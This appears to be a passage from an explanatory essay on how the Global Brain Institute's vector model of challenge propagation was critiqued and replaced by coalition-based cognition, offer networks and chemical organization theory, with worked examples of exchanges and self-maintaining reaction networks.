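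The model uses signs to tell problems from opportunities, but in latent semantic analysis the signs are arbitrary. The vector (−0.71, 0) would describe the first two messages just as well if all the others changed sign on that axis too. The method also ignores word order and largely misses negation, so "the treatment works" and "the treatment does not work" get almost the same vector, even though they describe very different situations for somebody who is ill. People who share a message on Twitter usually copy it unchanged, so Twitter data could show where messages go but very little about how agents relax challenges along the way. Email would be better, because a reply often adds part of a solution.

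"Better than chance" is also a low standard. Suppose an author has a hundred followers and one of them passes on a given message. Random guessing would pick the right person one time in a hundred. Always naming the follower who passes on the most messages might succeed one time in five, even though this rule ignores needs and skills. The model would have to beat simple rules like this one. It would also have to account for friends who read the same news, since a message may seem to travel from one to the other when both found it elsewhere.

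Some work on the test may have begun. The listener who saw no problem with the simulation's assumption also mentioned a "text analysis project", but could not tell what its hypothesis was. In the same discussion, Heylighen asked for concrete suggestions for testing the model with Wikipedia's data. The institute appears never to have published a result.

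## How the authors revised or replaced the model

The model's authors changed the theory without waiting for such a test. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas came to think that a theory of intelligence should explain where agents and their problems come from. The vector model takes both as given. Heylighen kept the agents and problems but stopped describing them with lists of numbers.

### Agents made of other agents

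Weinbaum's GBI Working Paper 2012-12, *A Framework for Scalable Cognition*, dates from the same year as the vector model and has "Propagation of Challenges" in its subtitle. Veitas and Weinbaum (2015), in *Living Cognitive Society*, cite it for their model of society, in which every element is a system of smaller elements. Their *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2014) describes a framework of the same name in more detail. "Scalable" means one description should fit cells, people and societies.

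In this framework, an agent's cognition consists of selecting which events matter to it and then selecting a response, and its own state must influence the result. Veitas and Weinbaum therefore count a thermostat as cognitive but not a pocket calculator, whose display depends only on the buttons pressed. This distinction is hard to maintain, since a thermostat's state also results from its past inputs.

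The bigger change is that several agents can take up a challenge together. If one neighbour smells smoke, another hears an alarm and a third has the key to the house, together they can recognise a fire and put it out. Veitas and Weinbaum call such a temporary group a coalition. It dissolves afterwards, but its members become more likely to form it again, especially if they succeeded. A coalition that keeps re-forming, like a volunteer fire brigade, counts as an agent and can join larger coalitions.

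Agents in the framework still learn by reinforcement, but they now learn which groups to join as well as whom to contact. Thirty agents can form 435 pairs but more than a billion groups, so no agent could keep a weight for every group. Veitas and Weinbaum instead have agents remember only the coalitions they have joined, and the memory fades if a coalition stays idle. Without this forgetting, agents would remain stuck in old groups and the network would lose its ability to adapt. The framework has no counterpart to the processing matrix and does not specify exactly how members join and coordinate, so anyone simulating it would have to invent those rules.

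### Where an agent begins and ends

Weinbaum and Veitas (2014), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, tried to describe how the boundary between an agent and its environment forms. They start with a population P of N simple agents that exchange signals. Some of these agents begin to coordinate and become a subset U, which acts as one larger agent. The rest, E = P − U, become its environment.

The paper draws on the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, who looked for such groups in the brain. They compared how much information a group's members share with each other with how much they share with everything outside the group. Suppose A, B and C each send a 0 or a 1 every second, both equally often. A and B match 90 percent of the time, A and C match 60 percent of the time, and B and C are related only through A. A and B then share 0.53 bits with each other, and as a pair they share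 0.03 bits with C. The ratio is about 18 for A and B but 0.05 for A and C, so the boundary belongs around A and B. The same calculation could have shown whether the agents in Busseniers's Matlab simulations formed "synergetic assemblies".

This finds a boundary once it exists but does not explain how it arose. Weinbaum and Veitas specify only the beginning and end of the process and leave the middle to a future "generative" model.

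In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) call this process individuation, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for how something becomes a distinct thing. Simondon's simplest example is a crystal growing in a solution, where each new layer provides the pattern for the next. Weinbaum and Veitas use the example of two people arguing. Each affects how the other sees the matter, and if they come to agree on some points that both will defend in future, they have become a small system with a position of its own. Their remaining differences may lead to further agreement or break the system apart. One cannot predict the result from their original opinions, because the argument changes what each of them thinks and wants.

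### The objection to problem-solving

*Open Ended Intelligence* criticises the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Weinbaum and Veitas object that this assumes an agent, an environment and a goal. Choosing a goal already defines a problem, and they think the more general kind of intelligence lies in forming the problem. A universal goal would not help, since any action that served one part of it would harm another. Their best example is evolution, where building a nest became a problem only once there were birds.

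Part of this criticism does not apply to the vector model. Weinbaum and Veitas object that the usual definition treats the environment as fixed, but in the vector model an agent's environment consists largely of other agents, whose behaviour changes as learning adjusts their links. Fixed needs are a greater weakness, because they cannot represent people who change their minds during an argument. A modeller can correct this by letting agents adapt their need vectors, as in Busseniers's ecosystem model.

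The criticism applies most strongly to the components of the vectors. Suppose A and B, the two farmers, start keeping bees. Their vectors contain only firewood and apples, so the model cannot represent a surplus of honey. The modeller could include honey from the start and set it to zero, but would have to anticipate that it would be needed. The list of agents has the same limitation. If A and B set up a company, it will have needs of its own, such as a licence, but the model will show only a strong link between A and B.

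Weinbaum and Veitas do not fully avoid the problem either, because the agents in their population P also start with input and output vectors. They regard these agents as the result of earlier individuation at a smaller scale, but a program has to start at some scale. Their objection therefore limits the vector model without making it useless. The model cannot explain how a company came to exist, but it can still describe how the company sends a customer's question to the right employee.

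Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative, open-ended intelligence, still lacks a measure, so no experiment could show that a network had gained any. By contrast, A and B relaxed 4.4 out of 7, and although that figure may be crude, another network can exceed it. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that a concept becomes harder to formalise as one removes its assumptions, and that theirs can "never be spoken of clearly". The lack of a measure matters all the more because they attribute some intelligence to galaxies, rivers and wars.

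Weinbaum developed the idea in a book, *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2022), and later in a seminar, *Open-ended Intelligence in the light of Gilbert Simondon's philosophy of individuation*, at the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), the Global Brain Institute's parent centre. Veitas took a more practical direction and aimed in his thesis for a computational model of individuation, but the thesis's OfferNets experiments were about offer networks, the subject Heylighen had turned to.

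### Offers and demands

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed offer networks in 2015 as a way for people to exchange goods and services without money. Heylighen connected them to challenge propagation by treating opportunities as offers and problems as demands. The rule A → B means that somebody will give B in return for A. A demand has the form ? → B, where the question mark stands for whatever it would take to obtain B. Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1 that rises when the rule succeeds, much as a link weight does.

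Heylighen set out the mathematical foundations in *The offer network protocol*, which appeared online in December 2016. The protocol defines agents, offers, needs and the rules that connect them. Matching algorithms search for self-sustaining groups, which produce everything they consume. The notation below is a reconstruction, and the example is invented.

A baker wants a shelf, a carpenter wants a repair to a tap, and a plumber wants bread:

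baker: shelf → loaf

carpenter: repair → shelf

plumber: loaf → repair

No two of them can trade, because in every pair one person has nothing the other wants. If we list loaves, shelves and repairs in that order, each exchange changes the supply as follows:

baker: (1, −1, 0)

carpenter: (0, 1, −1)

plumber: (−1, 0, 1)

The baker and carpenter together give (1, 0, −1), which leaves a loaf that neither wants and still needs a repair that neither can provide. All three give (0, 0, 0), so everyone gets what they asked for. A program can find this solution by drawing an arrow for each rule and looking for a path that returns to its starting point: shelf → loaf → repair → shelf.

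The quantities also have to match. Suppose the plumber wants two loaves per repair. Ten repairs then require twenty loaves. The baker wants twenty shelves for those loaves, and the carpenter wants twenty repairs for the shelves. The plumber has provided only ten repairs, and making more exchanges does not help.

Heylighen proposes fixing imperfect matches with gifts, which a reputation system would encourage. If somebody donates a loaf for every repair, the exchange works again. Gifts or loans can also get a loop moving when everyone in it is waiting for somebody else. For example, somebody who lends the baker a shelf gets one back when the carpenter has made it.

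The earlier theory never fully explained why an agent would pass a challenge on to a stranger. Offer networks solve this problem by giving everyone in the loop something in return. They also change how challenges reach the right agent. Heylighen wants algorithms to search a public database of offers and demands, which is closer to a central dispatcher than to a chain of acquaintances.

The later work drops the need vector and the processing matrix. A challenge can no longer be partly relaxed, so the baker either gets the shelf or does not. Heylighen also became more sceptical of adding up values. He objects to money because a single number cannot represent everything people care about, and because people cannot always say which of two things they prefer. The same objections apply to measuring distributed intelligence as a sum of benefits.

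The main practical difficulty is describing offers precisely enough for a program to match them. "Repair" could mean fixing a dripping tap or replacing a boiler. Heylighen expected this to make the system very complex, though current language models could probably do much of the describing and matching. SingularityNET's *Offer Network* recounts how the project, which aims to build a marketplace for AI services, took up the idea after a 2015 workshop in Brussels. The project's version also allows monetary exchanges, which gives up some of the original ambition but makes matches much easier to find.

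### Networks that sustain themselves

The three-way exchange is a small reaction network, a set of rules that turn some resources into others. Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio developed chemical organization theory, a method for finding the parts of such networks that can last. An early paper on the method, *Chemical organization theory*, suggested applying it beyond chemistry to economies, languages and social dynamics.

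A small invented example has four resources and four reactions:

1. grass + dung → 2 grass

2. cow + grass → cow + dung + milk

3. cow + milk → 2 cows

4. cow → dung

A set of resources is closed if its members cannot produce anything outside the set. Cow and grass are not a closed set, because reaction 2 adds dung and milk. Grass and dung form a closed set because they produce only more grass, but the dung runs out.

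A set is self-maintaining if all the reactions its members can trigger can run together without using up any member. A set that meets both conditions is called an organization. The four resources together meet both. If each reaction happens once, the amounts of grass, cows and milk stay the same and the amount of dung rises by one.

Veloz and Bassi (2026), in *Synergy and Complementarity*, give the general condition. Let S be a table of how much each reaction adds to or removes from each resource, and v a list of the rates at which the reactions run. A set is self-maintaining if some v gives every reaction that the set can trigger a positive rate, gives all others a rate of zero, and satisfies

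Sv ≥ 0

They also define a weaker condition, under which a set produces everything it consumes but perhaps not enough of it. The exchange with the greedy plumber meets only this weaker condition.

An organization can last, but it doesn't always. For example, a herd disappears if cows die faster than calves are born. If a system settles into a steady state, the resources present must form an organization, so the theory is useful mainly for ruling out sets of resources that don't.

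### What became of challenges

Heylighen's 2011 definitions of challenge and agent also apply to reaction networks. Grass is a challenge to the cow because it triggers reaction 2, and the cow is an agent because the reaction requires the cow but doesn't change it. *Relational agency* (2022) combines challenges, agents, condition-action rules and chemical organizations in one model.

A reaction can require several conditions at once, which the vector model could express only with extra components. But the absence of a resource cannot trigger a reaction. The vector model represented a shortage of firewood as a negative number, whereas a reaction network needs an additional resource, such as "hunger" or "cold", to start the search for what is missing.

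Needs no longer have to come from a list either. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains that in organizations of this kind, the network's continued existence determines what counts as success or failure. This partly answers Weinbaum and Veitas, because the goal arises together with the system that has it. New resources can also appear, as milk does when a cow eats grass. But the modeller still has to list every possible resource and reaction beforehand, so the farmers cannot discover an unlisted resource such as honey.

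Survival is also a poor substitute for benefit, because an economy can sustain itself for centuries while most of its members go hungry. Total benefit has faults, but it would rise if those members were fed.

Heylighen and Busseniers have used the theory mainly to study life. *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks* (Heylighen and Busseniers, 2022) describes a living system as a closed, self-maintaining network that must also recover from disturbances. *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks* (Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers, 2022) lists ways to do this, such as storing resources or having several ways to produce the same one. For example, a farmer can store hay and keep a second pasture.

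### The research programme today

By 2024, Heylighen was presenting chemical organization theory as a general language for complex systems in a review with Beigi and Veloz, *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*. The theory is hard to apply to large networks. Checking whether a given set is an organization is fairly easy, but deciding whether a network contains any organizations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers have applied the theory to early models of the bacterium *E. coli* with about 600 reactions. Models of human metabolism have more than 8,000 reactions, and a global offer network would have many millions.

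Veloz and Bassi reduce the work by combining small building blocks, each consisting of the resources one reaction needs and everything that reactions can produce from them. In the farm example, reaction 4 gives the block {cow, dung} and reaction 1 gives {grass, dung}. Together they trigger reaction 2, which neither could trigger alone. Veloz and Bassi call this synergy, giving a precise meaning to a word Heylighen had long used loosely. The first block also supplies dung that the second needs, a relationship they call complementarity.

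In 438 biological networks, the number of blocks grew roughly as the number of reactions to the power 0.71, so a network with ten times as many reactions has about five times as many blocks. The share of block pairs with the most basic kinds of synergy or complementarity fell as networks grew. These results are encouraging, but Veloz and Bassi have not yet turned them into an algorithm.

None of this work appears to use the vector model. The table S describes what reactions do to resources and has no entries for an agent's needs or skills. CLEA's *All events (since 2021)* lists a 2025 workshop on goal-directedness and a 2025 talk by Heylighen on the values of generative AI, but apparently nothing on challenge propagation in 2025 or 2026.

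In his 2026 paper on values, Heylighen criticises attempts to program explicit values into AI, but his argument is also a good reason not to return to the vectors. A preference vector requires numbers that even someone judging a product by only 24 criteria could not give, such as exactly how safe or elegant it was, or whether sustainability mattered three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The criteria might not even be additive.

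Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he describes reaching a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. The vector model could adopt part of this by replacing each need with a range. A farmer might want at least five loads of firewood and at most a certain level of noise, and only values outside these limits would count as problems. This would remove the awkward rule that more of everything is better, but the institute does not appear to have tried it.
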